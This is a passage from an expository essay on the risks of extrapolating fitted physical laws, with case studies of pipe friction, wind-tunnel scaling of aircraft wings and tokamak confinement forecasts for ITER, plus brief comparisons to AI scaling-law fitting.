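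Blasius's law has a theoretical basis too, so a derivation alone does not explain why Prandtl's law works where Blasius's fails. Lopez, Scarselli and colleagues point out in *Power law scaling of the friction factor in pipe flow* that Blasius's exponent follows from Kolmogorov's hypothesis that small eddies behave alike in all directions. Their simulations confirm this for the range where the law holds. The law fails when very large structures appear in the flow and begin to dominate the friction. Lopez and colleagues estimate that this happens at a Reynolds number of about 80,000, while Hof and colleagues estimate 62,500. The laminar formula, though exact, also fails when the flow changes, in its case from laminar to turbulent. The advantage of Prandtl's derivation is that its main assumption, a layer unaffected by either viscosity or the pipe's width, becomes more accurate as the Reynolds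 number rises.

### The Princeton Superpipe

To test the formulas beyond Nikuradse's range, researchers at Princeton built the Superpipe. The pipe is 129 millimetres across and carries air compressed to up to 187 atmospheres (Zagarola, Perry and Smits, 1997, *Log laws or power laws*). Compression lowers the air's kinematic viscosity by a factor of more than 100, so a pipe this size can cover Reynolds numbers from 31,000 to 35 million.

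Zagarola and Smits (1998) reported in *Mean-flow scaling of turbulent pipe flow* that friction at high Reynolds numbers was more than 5 per cent above Prandtl's prediction. They also found that the logarithmic layer is evident only above a Reynolds number of about 400,000. Prandtl had assumed the layer was present in all of Nikuradse's data, which started at a Reynolds number of 3,100. His constants were therefore a compromise between flows with and without the layer.

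McKeon and colleagues took new measurements with a smaller probe and improved the correction for the holes used to sense pressure, which lowered the measured friction by up to 1.6 per cent. To find where the logarithmic formula applies, they fitted it to many overlapping ranges of the data. If the flow has reached the right regime, every range should give the same constants. They tracked the von Kármán constant, κ, which sets the slope of the logarithm (C₁ = 0.814/κ), and found that it settled at about 0.42 only for Reynolds numbers between 310,000 and 18 million. For that range they recommend C₁ = 1.930 and C₂ = −0.537, which match the data to within 0.5 per cent.

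Forecasters in other fields could use this test because it detects drift that ordinary measures of fit miss. The correlation coefficient was at least 0.9997 in every range that McKeon and colleagues tabulated for the simple formula, even where κ had not settled. The drift at Reynolds numbers above 18 million probably comes from the correction for the pressure holes. That correction was itself an extrapolation in this range, and McKeon and colleagues suspect it was wrong.

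They call Prandtl's constants "unsuitable for extrapolation to high Reynolds numbers", but the error is small by engineering standards. Prandtl's law is 1.7 per cent below theirs at a Reynolds number of 10⁶ and 3.2 per cent below at 10⁸. Some of this error does not come from extrapolation, since Prandtl's law already differed from the Princeton measurements by 2 per cent at 1.8 million, well inside Nikuradse's range. Zagarola and colleagues put the uncertainty of Nikuradse's friction measurements at more than three times that of their own. A derived formula can extrapolate far better than a fitted power law and still need its constants adjusted when data from the new range arrive.

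Other laboratories disagree with Princeton about whether to recalibrate Prandtl's law up or down. Furuichi and Terao (2013), in *Friction factor for high Reynolds number*, measured water flows in Japan at Reynolds numbers up to 17.7 million. Above 100,000, they found less friction than the law predicts, whereas Princeton had found more. Pirozzoli, Romero and colleagues (2021), in *One-point statistics for turbulent pipe flow up to Re_τ ≈ 6000*, simulated flows up to 285,000 and also found less friction than predicted, by about 2 per cent. Their constants imply about 4 per cent less at 10 million. They could not explain why their results disagree with Princeton's.

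Researchers agree more closely on where the regime begins. In later work at the Japanese facility, Furuichi, Wada and colleagues found that the constants of the velocity law vary with Reynolds number below 500,000 and stay fixed above it (*Friction factor and mean velocity profile for turbulent pipe flow*). That is close to the Princeton threshold. Nagib, Lazzarini and colleagues (*High Reynolds number trends of centerline mean velocity and normal stress*, 2025) put the start of high-Reynolds-number behaviour at the equivalent of about 500,000 for the centre of an Italian pipe, though it may not be fully established until 1.3 million. They also found that electronic noise in the probes had caused a puzzling rise in the Superpipe's turbulence readings at the highest Reynolds numbers, which could easily have been mistaken for a new regime.

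### A power law with a changing exponent

Barenblatt, Chorin and Prostokishin (2014), in *Turbulent flows at very large Reynolds numbers*, reject the logarithmic law altogether. They object to its derivation, which drops viscosity by assuming that, far enough from the wall, the overall Reynolds number of the flow no longer affects how speed increases with distance. They argue that the effect persists and fades only slowly, and they derive a power law for the speed with exponent 3/(2 ln Re).

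The exponent is 0.130 at a Reynolds number of 10⁵ and 0.086 at 3.5 × 10⁷. It equals one seventh, the value Blasius assumed for the velocity profile, at a Reynolds number of about 36,000. On this view, his law was a good approximation near the middle of its range and was bound to fail further out. The remaining constants come from Nikuradse's data, and Barenblatt and his co-authors insist on keeping them fixed for all later experiments. They also point out that published values of κ, which is supposed to be universal, range from 0.3 to 0.45.

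The dispute affects friction estimates less than you might expect from its tone. The next table gives the friction factor from each formula at Re = 3.5 × 10⁷.

| Formula | Highest Reynolds number in the fitted data | λ | Compared with McKeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasius | about 100,000 | 0.0041 | 41 per cent lower |
| Logarithmic, fitted at 10⁴ and 10⁵ | 100,000 | 0.0064 | 8 per cent lower |
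| Logarithmic, Pirozzoli and colleagues | 285,000 | 0.0065 | 7 per cent lower |
| Barenblatt and co-authors | 3.2 million | 0.0068 | 3 per cent lower |
| Prandtl | 3.2 million | 0.0068 | 3 per cent lower |
| McKeon and colleagues | 18 million | 0.0070 | |

Barenblatt's and Prandtl's formulas differ by less than 1 per cent, although they rest on opposite assumptions. Only the power law with a fixed exponent is badly wrong.

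The velocity measurements are a stricter test, and Zagarola and colleagues used them to respond to an earlier version of Barenblatt's theory. With the constants from Nikuradse's data, the power law agreed poorly with the Superpipe's velocities, especially at a Reynolds number of 35 million. Refitting the constants to their own data improved the agreement a great deal. But more than 5 per cent of the points were still off by 1 to 2.2 per cent, while the measurements were accurate to 0.57 per cent, and the errors formed a pattern that changed with Reynolds number, which random scatter would not do. This pattern is better evidence against the formula than the size of the errors, which a less accurate experiment would have hidden.

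In *Analysis of Experimental Investigations of Self-Similar Intermediate Structures in Zero-Pressure Boundary Layers*, Barenblatt and his co-authors blamed the pipe, saying that its insufficiently polished walls affected the data at Reynolds numbers of 1 million and above.

A wall that is smooth enough at one Reynolds number may be too rough at a higher one. Cheng and colleagues describe a theory by Nigel Goldenfeld in which the effect of roughness depends on Re^(3/4) × r/D, where r is the height of the grains on the wall and D is the pipe's diameter. Each tenfold increase in Reynolds number therefore requires a wall 5.6 times smoother to keep the effect the same. When this quantity is large, friction stops depending on Reynolds number and depends only on r/D. An engineer who left out roughness after tests at low Reynolds numbers would see no error until the pipe was in use at higher ones.

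The charge seems exaggerated for the Superpipe, though. *Revisiting the quest for a universal log-law* (2017) reports widespread agreement that roughness significantly affected only the three velocity profiles at the highest Reynolds numbers. McKeon and colleagues cite a study of the pipe's surface according to which roughness effects begin at a Reynolds number of about 27 million, above the range they used for their constants.

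Barenblatt and his co-authors nevertheless read the Superpipe data as confirming their power law, and were still replying to critics in *On the problem of turbulent flows in pipes* (2015). The logarithmic law is better supported at high Reynolds numbers, because the power law's errors follow a pattern and the logarithmic law's constants are stable. But Barenblatt's objection that those constants are not universal is partly justified. Prandtl's friction law implies κ = 0.407, Pirozzoli and colleagues obtain 0.387, and Nagib and colleagues obtain 0.44 at the centre of the pipe. *Scaling of global properties of fluctuating and mean streamwise velocities* (2021) finds that logarithmic and power-law expressions describe the Superpipe velocities equally well, and favours the logarithm only because it becomes independent of Reynolds number.

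It is also unclear how friction behaves as the Reynolds number keeps rising. Dubrulle (2024), in *Log at first sight*, writes that McKeon and colleagues apparently settled the argument in favour of the logarithm and that nobody has produced better data since. She also shows that another power law, with a slowly falling exponent, fits their measurements about as well at high Reynolds numbers. Her formula and theirs agree to within 1 per cent at a Reynolds number of 3.5 × 10⁷. At 10¹² hers gives 17 per cent more friction, and in the limit hers levels off at about 0.00036 while theirs falls to zero. *Efficiency of turbulence* (2025) gives another formula in which friction levels off, and it also fits the Princeton data closely. Only measurements at much higher Reynolds numbers could show whether friction levels off or keeps falling. The formulas AI developers fit to training loss have the same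 problem.

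## Aircraft wings in wind tunnels: a flow that changes between model and flight

Pipe researchers at Princeton could reach high Reynolds numbers by compressing air in a small pipe. A wing is harder to test, because a model of a fast aircraft also has to match its Mach number, the speed relative to that of sound, so an engineer can't compensate for a small model by blowing the air faster. Mason, in *Transonic Aerodynamics Wind Tunnel Testing Considerations*, gives a formula for what is left:

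Re ∝ p·M·L / T^1.4

Here p is the air's pressure, M the Mach number, L the length of the model and T the absolute temperature. At the same pressure, temperature and Mach number, a 1:25 model has 1/25 of the full-size aircraft's Reynolds number.

Tunnel operators usually match the Mach number of flight but accept a lower Reynolds number. *Reynolds Number Scaling at Transonic Speeds* (Laster, Stanewsky and colleagues, 1998) puts the shortfall at a factor of ten or more for nearly all aircraft. This extrapolation is short compared with those in ship testing, but it has produced some large errors.

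### What determines the position of the shock

When an aircraft flies at about Mach 0.8, the air over the top of the wing speeds up and exceeds the speed of sound. It returns to subsonic speed at a shock wave, a thin front where the pressure jumps. The position of this shock affects how lift is distributed along the chord, the line from the wing's front edge to its rear edge.

Viscosity matters mainly in the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface. The thickness of a turbulent boundary layer, as a fraction of the chord, falls roughly with the fifth root of the Reynolds number. A model tested at a tenth of the flight Reynolds number therefore has a layer about 1.6 times as thick, relative to its chord, as the aircraft's. Air in the layer moves against rising pressure, first through the shock and then towards the rear edge, and a thicker layer separates from the surface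 sooner.

Separation near the rear edge can move a shock well ahead of it. *Correlation of Data Related to Shock-Induced Trailing-Edge Separation* (Cahill and Connor, 1979) explains that the pressure rise through the shock has to fit both the supersonic flow in front and the subsonic flow behind. Separation keeps the pressure at the rear edge low, which changes the whole flow behind the shock, and the shock moves forward until the pressure rise fits both flows again. Engineers demonstrated this on a model by fixing small vanes, called vortex generators, to the wing behind the shock, at 70 per cent of the chord. The vanes removed the separation near the rear edge, which moved the shock.

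### The C-141

The C-141 was an American military transport of the 1960s. At Mach 0.75, before any shock had formed, the pressure pattern on its wing was nearly the same in flight as in the tunnel. At Mach 0.85 the patterns were quite different, and the shock was about 20 per cent of the chord further back in flight. The lift therefore acted further back, and pushed the nose down more than the designers had expected. Cahill and Connor point out that such errors are most likely at high speed and high lift, the conditions that determine how strong the wing must be.

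*Wind-Tunnel–Flight Correlation of Shock-Induced Separated Flow*, by NASA's Loving, describes the search for the cause. One possible cause was flexibility, since a real wing twists more under load than a stiff model does. Tunnel tests with several amounts of twist showed that twist contributed little.

Loving then turned to the boundary layer, which is turbulent over almost the whole wing of a large aircraft. To make it turbulent on a small model too, engineers trip it by sticking a narrow strip of roughness near the front of the wing, much as they fix studs near the bow of a ship model in a towing tank. The strip on the C-141 model made the boundary layer turbulent, but the layer started to thicken near the front of the wing and was too thick at the rear.

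Loving moved the strip back in stages from 7.5 to 50 per cent of the chord, and then removed it. The flow stayed laminar over more of the wing, the turbulent layer had less distance to grow, and the shock moved back. With no strip, the shock was almost where it was in flight, and the boundary layer at the rear edge was calculated to be as thick, relative to the chord, as on the aircraft. The changes made the model more realistic at the rear of the wing, where the separation began, although less realistic at the front.

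This was good evidence but not conclusive, because Loving already knew the flight result and had adjusted the model until it agreed. He called the conclusion tentative. Stronger support came in 1975, when Lockheed tested half of a C-141 model at Reynolds numbers between those of the earlier tunnel tests and those of flight. According to Cahill and Connor, these tests showed that Reynolds number accounted for the entire discrepancy, once the comparison allowed for the local angle between the wing and the air. Wing flexing changes that angle, so the comparison still needed a correction for flexing.

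### Extending the curve

The 1975 tests also showed that no simple extension of the low-Reynolds-number curves would have predicted the flight result. The shape of the curve depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. At small angles there is no strong separation at any Reynolds number, and the shock moves little. At intermediate angles the flow can be badly separated on the model but attached in flight, so as the Reynolds number rises, the shock moves back quickly at first and then hardly at all. At large angles some separation remains throughout, and the shock moves more gradually.

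Cahill and Connor had more success by plotting the pressure at the rear edge against a single variable that combined the Mach number, the pressure rise and the shock's position. For each point along the wingspan, most measurements fell close to one curve. Raising the Reynolds number shifted this curve without changing its shape, and the shifts followed the same trend on the C-141, the larger C-5A and a research model. An engineer could therefore measure the curve in an ordinary tunnel and shift it to the flight Reynolds number.

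They tried this on the C-141, using tunnel data at Reynolds numbers up to 10 million to forecast the pressures at 72 million. The forecast put the shock further back by 10 per cent of the chord and agreed fairly well with two sets of flight measurements. But the common trend was based partly on C-141 flight data, so this was not a true hold-out test. They had also found the combination of variables by trial and error, and a forecast for 25 million agreed less well at small angles of attack. The method is still more convincing than extrapolating the shock's position directly, because it tracks the separation that moves the shock.

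Laster and colleagues tested the simpler approach on drag. They used a one-tenth scale model of the Alpha Jet, a small military aircraft, in an ordinary tunnel and in one that could reach flight Reynolds numbers. At Mach 0.835 they fitted a power law, C_D = A·Re^B, to the data from the ordinary tunnel. Even after they adjusted the fit to match the second tunnel at a Reynolds number of 10 million, it overpredicted drag at higher Reynolds numbers. The usual alternative, which corrects only for the change in skin friction, underpredicted drag at a Reynolds number of 20 million in tests at Mach 0.6. Both methods assume that features such as separation are present at every Reynolds number or at none, which Laster and colleagues write is rarely true over a wide range.

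A trend can even reverse. Haines (1994), in *Scale Effects on Aircraft and Weapon Aerodynamics*, reports calculations for a modern wing section in which the drag due to the shock fell until the Reynolds number reached about 20 million, then rose slightly. The shock had moved back onto a more steeply curved part of the surface and begun to strengthen. Haines expected a larger rise on future wings designed with the shock further back.

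### The C-5A and errors in both directions

Black and Shadow (1967) tested a model of the C-5A, a very large military transport, at about 1:44 scale (*Effects of Reynolds Number Variation on the Stability and Axial-Force Characteristics*). When they raised the Reynolds number from 2.1 to 4.2 million, at Mach numbers from 0.700 to 0.785, lift and pitching moment changed little and drag generally fell.

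The C-5A's drag rise, the Mach number above which drag increases steeply on this kind of transport, was higher in flight than the tunnel tests had indicated. The aircraft could therefore cruise faster than forecast.

Black and Shadow may still have been right about lift and pitching moment. Laster and colleagues note that these usually depend little on Reynolds number until the flow separates enough to shake the aircraft (buffet), while drag and the drag rise are usually very sensitive to it. The tests also covered only a doubling of the Reynolds number, and the C-5A flew at 40 to 90 million, another 10 to 20 times higher, so a result that stayed steady in the tests gives little assurance about flight.

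Wahls (2001), in *The National Transonic Facility*, lists nine aircraft whose behaviour in flight surprised their designers. Six of them appear below.

| Aircraft | Flight compared with the forecast | Is Reynolds number the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| C-141 | Shock further back, higher wing loading | Yes, confirmed by tests at intermediate values |
| DC-8 with a prototype engine housing | More drag | Yes, according to Haines |
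| C-5A | Later drag rise, faster cruise | Probably |
| DC-10 with drooped ailerons | Expected benefit missing | Not established by Wahls |
| XB-70 supersonic bomber | More drag and fuel use in passing Mach 1 | Not established by Wahls |
| Space Shuttle | Different loads on ascent and different pitching | Not established by Wahls |

Wahls writes that "a number" of such discrepancies can confidently be traced to testing at low Reynolds numbers, but he does not say which. Tunnel walls, model supports and unsteady air in the tunnel can also cause errors. On the DC-8, according to Haines, the boundary layers on the wing, the engine housing and the pylon joining them were thinner in flight than in the tunnel, which made the shock in the channel between them stronger and further back. The evidence for the C-5A is indirect. Its wing follows the same trend with Reynolds number as the C-141's, and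 testing at too low a Reynolds number often gives a late drag rise. NASA tested two Shuttle models at near-flight Reynolds numbers in 1985, but problems with the data left the question open.

The list of surprises includes errors in both directions. Thinner boundary layers delayed the drag rise on one aircraft and increased the drag around an engine on another, so designers can't assume that a low-Reynolds-number forecast is conservative. The list leaves out the aircraft that flew as expected, so we can't tell from it how often forecasts fail.

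### Tripping and borrowed corrections

Loving's experiment suggested a simple remedy: place the strip further back, so that a small model has the boundary layer of a larger one. (AI researchers do something comparable when they alter small networks to make them fail in the ways large ones do.) Haines estimates from calculations for a modern wing section that, if the flow becomes turbulent at 35 per cent of the chord, a test at a Reynolds number of 2.5 million is equivalent to one at 7.4 million with the strip near the front. This roughly triples the effective Reynolds number, but a large transport aircraft flies at a much higher one.

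The strip also can't make everything match at once. In one case that Haines cites, the right position ranged from 15 to 44 per cent of the chord, depending on which property of the boundary layer the engineer wanted to reproduce. In another set of tests, engineers placed strips that should have made an aileron as effective at a Reynolds number of 5 million as at 25 million, but they did not. Haines still recommends the technique to reduce the extrapolation, not to replace it.

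A very common approach is to borrow a correction from an earlier aircraft. The engineer takes the difference between tunnel and flight results for a similar design, adds it to the tunnel results for the new one and, as Wahls puts it, "hopes for the best". Like the allowances that ship designers add, this correction includes the effects of everything that differed between tunnel and flight for the earlier aircraft, whether or not anyone understood them. It is right only if all those effects recur with the new design.

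Predicting a new aircraft's flight behaviour from earlier aircraft works better for airliners, which mostly develop in small steps from designs with plenty of flight data. New military aircraft are often too different from their predecessors. Laster and colleagues write that almost every military programme has had significant surprises in flight, citing the F/A-18E/F fighter, which could suddenly drop a wing. Haines warns that even for the next aircraft in a family, an explanation of the last result may not help to predict the new one. His advice is to "understand the flow" instead of using the last aircraft's numbers.

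Understanding the physics has improved some forecasts. For the Airbus A310-300, engineers calculated how the drag due to the shock would change between the tunnel's Reynolds number and that of flight, and added this change to the usual extrapolation. This brought the forecast much closer to the drag measured in flight, especially just above cruising speed. Haines reports similar agreement for the A320.

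Engineers also had rules for how large the Reynolds number needed to be. One recommendation from 1961 was to test at 3 to 9 million, on the view that going above 10 million would gain little. This rule rested largely on intuition, unlike the limiting criteria for hydraulic models. Haines no longer considered 6 million adequate.

### Cooling the tunnel

Mason's formula shows how to avoid most of the extrapolation. Raising the pressure increases the Reynolds number, but it also increases the force on the model and bends it. Lowering the temperature also increases the Reynolds number, but leaves the force almost unchanged at a given Mach number and pressure. It also lowers the speed of sound, so the fan needs less power.

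NASA's National Transonic Facility in Virginia, in operation since 1984, uses both methods. It circulates nitrogen at temperatures typically down to −157°C and at pressures up to about 8.5 atmospheres. By the formula, cooling the gas from 49°C to −157°C raises the Reynolds number about fourfold, and the pressure raises it another eightfold. Operators can also vary temperature and pressure separately, which is useful because a model's bending often changes the results about as much as Reynolds number does, and in the opposite direction.

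For a Boeing 767, the tunnel can reach the flight Reynolds number of 40 million. Engineers fitted the model wing with scaled-down vortex generators, vanes 0.6 millimetres high, and measured how they changed the pitching moment. The results agreed closely with flight. Tests in the tunnel have also revealed problems before an aircraft was built. McDonnell Douglas had designed an advanced wing using data at low Reynolds numbers. At high Reynolds numbers, the wing tended to form two shocks instead of one, its ailerons became less effective and the engines caused more drag than expected.

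Conditions in a tunnel can still differ from those in flight when both numbers match. At the same Reynolds number, Laster and colleagues measured a drag coefficient on the Alpha Jet model about 0.001 lower in this tunnel than in the ordinary one, a difference of several per cent. They attribute it mainly to wall interference. An engineer who combined low-Reynolds-number data from one tunnel with high-Reynolds-number data from the other could easily mistake the difference for a scale effect.

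By 2001, airliner models in the facility were also vibrating so much at high angles of attack that engineers had to stop tests before covering the range they wanted. The similar European tunnel had the same problem. Engineers therefore lacked data near and beyond the onset of buffet, where separated flow makes extrapolation least reliable. Cold tunnels are also slow to use. NASA and the Department of Defense studied a faster tunnel for routine development work and found that it would cost more than a billion dollars to reach a Reynolds number of just 30 million. Laster and colleagues concluded that designers would have to keep extrapolating for the foreseeable future.

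## Fusion reactors: a power law fitted across many machines

Designers of fusion reactors have to rely on a fitted formula, whereas aircraft engineers can shorten an extrapolation by cooling the wind tunnel. The largest fusion machine now under construction is about twice the size of any measured so far.

That machine, ITER, is a tokamak, which holds a hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Its designers need to forecast the energy confinement time, τ_E, the thermal energy in the plasma divided by the power that leaks out. A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of 3 seconds. At a given heating power, a longer confinement time means the plasma stores more energy and is closer to sustaining its own reactions.

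An international partnership is building ITER in southern France to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the heating power supplied from outside. According to *Assessment of the baseline scenario at q95~ 3 for ITER*, that goal assumes that the plasma will hold its heat as well as the standard formula predicts. Physicists still rely on the formula because the turbulence that carries heat out of the plasma is too complex to predict reliably from first principles, a challenge that Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) call unresolved in *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*.

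### The formula

The standard formula dates from 1998 and has the name IPB98(y,2). It applies to the H-mode, a state in which the edge of the plasma insulates well:

τ_E = 0.0562 · I^0.93 · B^0.15 · n^0.41 · P^(−0.69) · R^1.97 · κ^0.78 · ε^0.58 · M^0.19

Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues (2018), in *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, give the values for ITER.

| Symbol | Quantity | ITER |
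|---|---|---|
| I | Electric current in the plasma, million amperes | 15 |
| B | Magnetic field, tesla | 5.3 |
| n | Electron density, 10¹⁹ per cubic metre | 10.3 |
| P | Power lost from the plasma, megawatts | 87 |
| R | Major radius (centre of the doughnut to the middle of the tube), metres | 6.2 |
| κ | Elongation (height of the plasma's cross-section divided by its width) | 1.7 |
| ε | Half the plasma's width divided by R | 0.32 |
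| M | Average mass of the fuel atoms, atomic units | 2.5 |

These values give a confinement time of 3.62 seconds. The negative exponent on power means heating the plasma harder makes it lose energy faster. Doubling the power cuts the confinement time by 38 per cent, so the stored energy rises by only 24 per cent.

Each tokamak in the database has its own builder and peculiarities, machines that are large in one respect tend to be large in others, and ITER, the target of the forecast, is larger than all of them. The largest tokamaks in the database have a major radius of about 3 metres. The longest confinement times are about 1 second, less than a third of the forecast for ITER. Analysts who fit one formula to the models of several AI developers have similar data.

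### Predictors that move together

Bigger tokamaks usually have more current and more heating. Verdoolaege and colleagues found that the logarithm of current had a correlation of 0.83 with that of power and 0.69 with that of radius. If every builder had doubled the current whenever they doubled the radius, the data would determine only the sum of the two exponents. Formulas in which the improvement came from size, from current or from any mixture of the two would then fit equally well.

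This can matter a great deal for a new machine that departs from the old pattern, though it matters little for one that follows it. In *Scalings for tokamak energy confinement*, Yushmanov, Takizuka and colleagues (1990) used it to explain why rival formulas for the L-mode, a state with poorer confinement, disagreed about ITER. Two of the formulas, Kaye-Big and Goldston, each accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in the data. They differed mainly in the exponent they gave to a combination of radius, width and elongation. That combination was between 0.8 and 1.1 in every existing tokamak listed, so its exponent hardly affected the fit. In the ITER design of the time it was about 1.6. This factor alone put the Kaye-Big forecast for ITER 28 per cent below that of a compromise formula and the Goldston forecast 21 per cent above it.

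Yushmanov and colleagues also asked how many of their measurements were independent. An ordinary least-squares calculation with some 1,200 measurements gave an uncertainty of ±14 per cent for ITER. But measurements from the same tokamak share its peculiarities, and when the calculation allowed for differences between machines, the uncertainty rose to about 40 per cent. In the forecast-variance formula for a straight line, this amounts to counting machines instead of measurements.

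The database has since grown, but two machines dominate it. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 7,546 measurements from 18 tokamaks. JET, in England, supplied 41 per cent of the measurements, and ASDEX Upgrade, in Germany, supplied 28 per cent.

### Forecasts and intervals in the 1990s

Data from a small machine can affect the forecast for a large one surprisingly strongly. In the early 1990s, the design for ITER had a major radius of 8.1 metres and a current of 24 million amperes. *Projection of ITER Performance Using the Multi-Machine L- and H-Mode Databases* (Kaye, Snipes and colleagues, 1994) forecast a confinement time of 5.5 ± 0.9 seconds.

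That forecast depended on a correction for PDX, a Princeton tokamak with a radius of 1.45 metres. Its exhaust chamber was more closed than in most machines, which improved its confinement, so the analysts reduced the PDX confinement times before fitting. The size of the reduction depended on a constant that they set at 2. Raising the constant to 6, the top of the range they considered plausible from the PDX data, lowered the ITER forecast to 2.6 seconds. The higher constant gave PDX longer confinement times, and because PDX was small, this flattened the trend with size and cut the exponent on radius from 2.60 to 1.79. The stated uncertainty of 0.9 seconds did not reflect this sensitivity to the constant.

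Four years later, the same international group published intervals that reflected the uncertainty much more fully. Thomsen, Bracco and colleagues (1998), in *Latest results from the ITER H-mode confinement and threshold databases*, forecast a confinement time of 6 seconds for the large ITER design, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.4 to 6.8 seconds if the true relation was a power law. They also found that some formulas that curve on logarithmic axes fitted the data better than any power law, and allowing for those widened the interval to 3.5 to 8 seconds. ITER was more than four standard deviations from the centre of the data along the direction in which the data varied most, so even a slight curve could change the forecast substantially.

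These intervals do not apply directly to the current ITER design, which is smaller than the earlier one. The formula behind the 6-second forecast gives about 4.0 seconds for this design, so most of the drop from 6 to 3.62 seconds came from shrinking the machine rather than from changing the law.

### New walls and a new exponent

Most of the machines behind the 1998 formula had carbon on the surfaces facing the plasma, but ITER needs metal. JET and ASDEX Upgrade have since been refitted with metal walls. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) added results from the refitted machines and fitted a new formula, ITPA20. It predicts an energy confinement time of 3.07 seconds for ITER, give or take 0.46, which is 15 per cent below the 1998 formula's prediction. The exponent on radius fell from 1.97 to 1.71, and to 1.19 in a variant fitted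 to machines and conditions more like ITER's.

The fall to 1.19 would by itself greatly reduce the confinement time predicted for a large machine, but the other exponents changed too. The exponent on current is 1.29 instead of 0.93 in the variant, which *VSC* (2026), a description of reactor-design software, prints in full. JET, which has a radius of about 2.9 metres, ran at 4.1 million amperes in its record fusion experiment of 1997. Going from JET to ITER, the old formula multiplies the confinement time by 4.5 for the larger size and by 3.3 for the larger current, or 15 in all. The variant multiplies it by 2.5 and 5.3, or 13 in all. The two formulas predict similar improvements over JET, but size contributes more than current in the old formula and much less in the variant.

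Wall material had varied so little by 1998 that its effect on confinement was hidden. *Assessment of the baseline scenario* reports that metal-walled tokamaks often reach only 80 to 90 per cent of the confinement that IPB98(y,2) predicts, and match the prediction only with strong heating and high plasma pressure. Butt and colleagues estimate that metal walls reduce confinement by about 10 per cent in their simplest formula and 15 per cent in more complicated ones.

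### Why the exponent drifted

In *Confinement scaling with machine size*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted the same power law to three versions of the database to trace the fall in the size exponent. They left out spherical tokamaks, which are shaped roughly like a cored apple and behave differently.

| Database version | Measurements used | Exponent on radius | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,244 | 1.7 | 0.98 |
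| 2004 | 2,533 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| 2020 | 5,919 | 1.3 | 0.96 |

The exponent drifted while R², the share of the variation in the data that the formula accounts for, stayed at 0.96 or above. The tokamak law therefore fails the test of stable constants that McKeon and colleagues applied to pipe friction.

Hall and colleagues considered whether correlated predictors could explain the fall in the size exponent from 1.7 to 1.3. They found that the correlations inflated the variance of the exponents on current and radius more than fivefold, but with thousands of measurements the standard errors were still too small to explain the fall. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it treats measurements from 15 machines as independent, an assumption that Yushmanov and colleagues had found very misleading. Hall and colleagues' other argument is better. They divided the data into two groups with very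 different size exponents, and the predictors were correlated in much the same way in both, so the correlations are unlikely to explain the difference.

To find those groups, a computer search split each batch of newly added data in two. One part, combined with the older data, had to preserve the old size exponent. The other had to pull the exponent down as far as possible while containing as few points as possible. Fitted separately, the two groups in the latest database give these results:

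| | Exponent on radius | ITER forecast | SPARC forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable group | 1.7 | 3.8 s | 0.88 s |
| Unfavourable group | 0.56 | 1.9 s | 0.46 s |

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a much smaller tokamak with a very strong magnetic field. Both formulas fit their own groups about equally well.

The split by itself proves little, because a search for points that lower an exponent will find some. It is interesting only if those points share a physical property.

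### Finding ITER's regime

Hall and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort points into groups, to tell the two groups apart. The most useful predictors were four dimensionless numbers:

- the plasma's pressure relative to that of the magnetic field, in a normalised form
- the collisionality, which measures how often particles collide
- the safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist
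- the gyroradius, the radius of the circles that ions trace around field lines, relative to the plasma's size.

The same four ranked highest for the data added by 2004 and for the data added by 2020, although the two batches shared no points. This is the best evidence that the groups are more than a product of the search. The unfavourable points cluster in two regions, one with low pressure and moderate to high collisionality, the other with high pressure and low collisionality. Most favourable points lie between them, as do ITER and SPARC, each of which the classifier placed in the favourable group with a probability of 84 per cent.

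On a plot of size alone, ITER lies beyond the existing data, and the plot can't show which of the two formulas applies to it. But a machine half as large can have the same pressure ratio, collisionality and safety factor, and if those numbers determine the mechanism of heat loss, its results are relevant to ITER. The same reasoning applies to a small sphere in a fast wind. The relative gyroradius, however, does not match, just as one number does not match in a ship model. It shrinks as the machine grows, and ITER's will be smaller than in existing tokamaks, so physicists have to extrapolate in that number.

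The 84 per cent is less reliable than it looks. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group, was 77 per cent for the first batch of new data and 74 per cent for the second, where random guessing would score 50. It therefore misclassifies roughly one in four points, all of them from existing machines. Hall and colleagues also added artificial examples of the rarer group for training, which helps a classifier find that group but can distort its probabilities. The four predictors don't include wall material. *Assessment of the baseline scenario* found that metal-walled machines had not yet reached low collisionality in H-mode, so the evidence from conditions close to ITER's comes disproportionately from carbon-walled machines.

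The result makes the favourable formula the better choice for predicting ITER's confinement time, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter time. Still, 1.9 seconds is not a serious forecast, because Hall and colleagues regard the unfavourable formula as a description of its data rather than a tool for prediction.

### Predicting the next tokamak

A hold-out test can show how well such formulas have extrapolated in the past if the held-out data lie outside the range used for the fit. Holding out measurements at random mostly tests a formula on machines already included in the fit. When Wang and colleagues did this, a power law fitted to the remaining data had an R² of 0.92 on the held-out measurements. When they instead held out every measurement from a plasma with a major radius above 3 metres, the R² was 0.35. Part of the drop may come from a narrower spread of confinement times in the second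 held-out group, since R² measures errors relative to that spread.

More flexible formulas did not reliably fix the problem. One kind of neural network scored highest on the random test, at 0.97, but averaged 0.36 on the large machines, where its results varied widely between training runs. On machines with strong magnetic fields, it did far worse than guessing a constant would have, while the power law scored 0.78.

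Butt and colleagues came closer to the real problem by predicting each tokamak from those that started operating before it. The typical error was smallest with only three predictors (current, power and radius) and grew as they added more. The extra predictors improved the fit to older machines by capturing quirks of those machines. However, systematic bias was lowest with five predictors, so the best number is open to argument.

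Their three-predictor formula, with the penalty for metal walls, gives a confinement time of about 2.9 seconds for ITER, which is 20 per cent below IPB98(y,2) and close to ITPA20. A shortfall of that size would considerably reduce fusion performance. By their reasoning, a standard measure of that performance, the product of density, temperature and confinement time, varies with the square of the confinement quality. They suggest that designers of metal-walled reactors plan for more plasma current.

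### When the forecast can be tested

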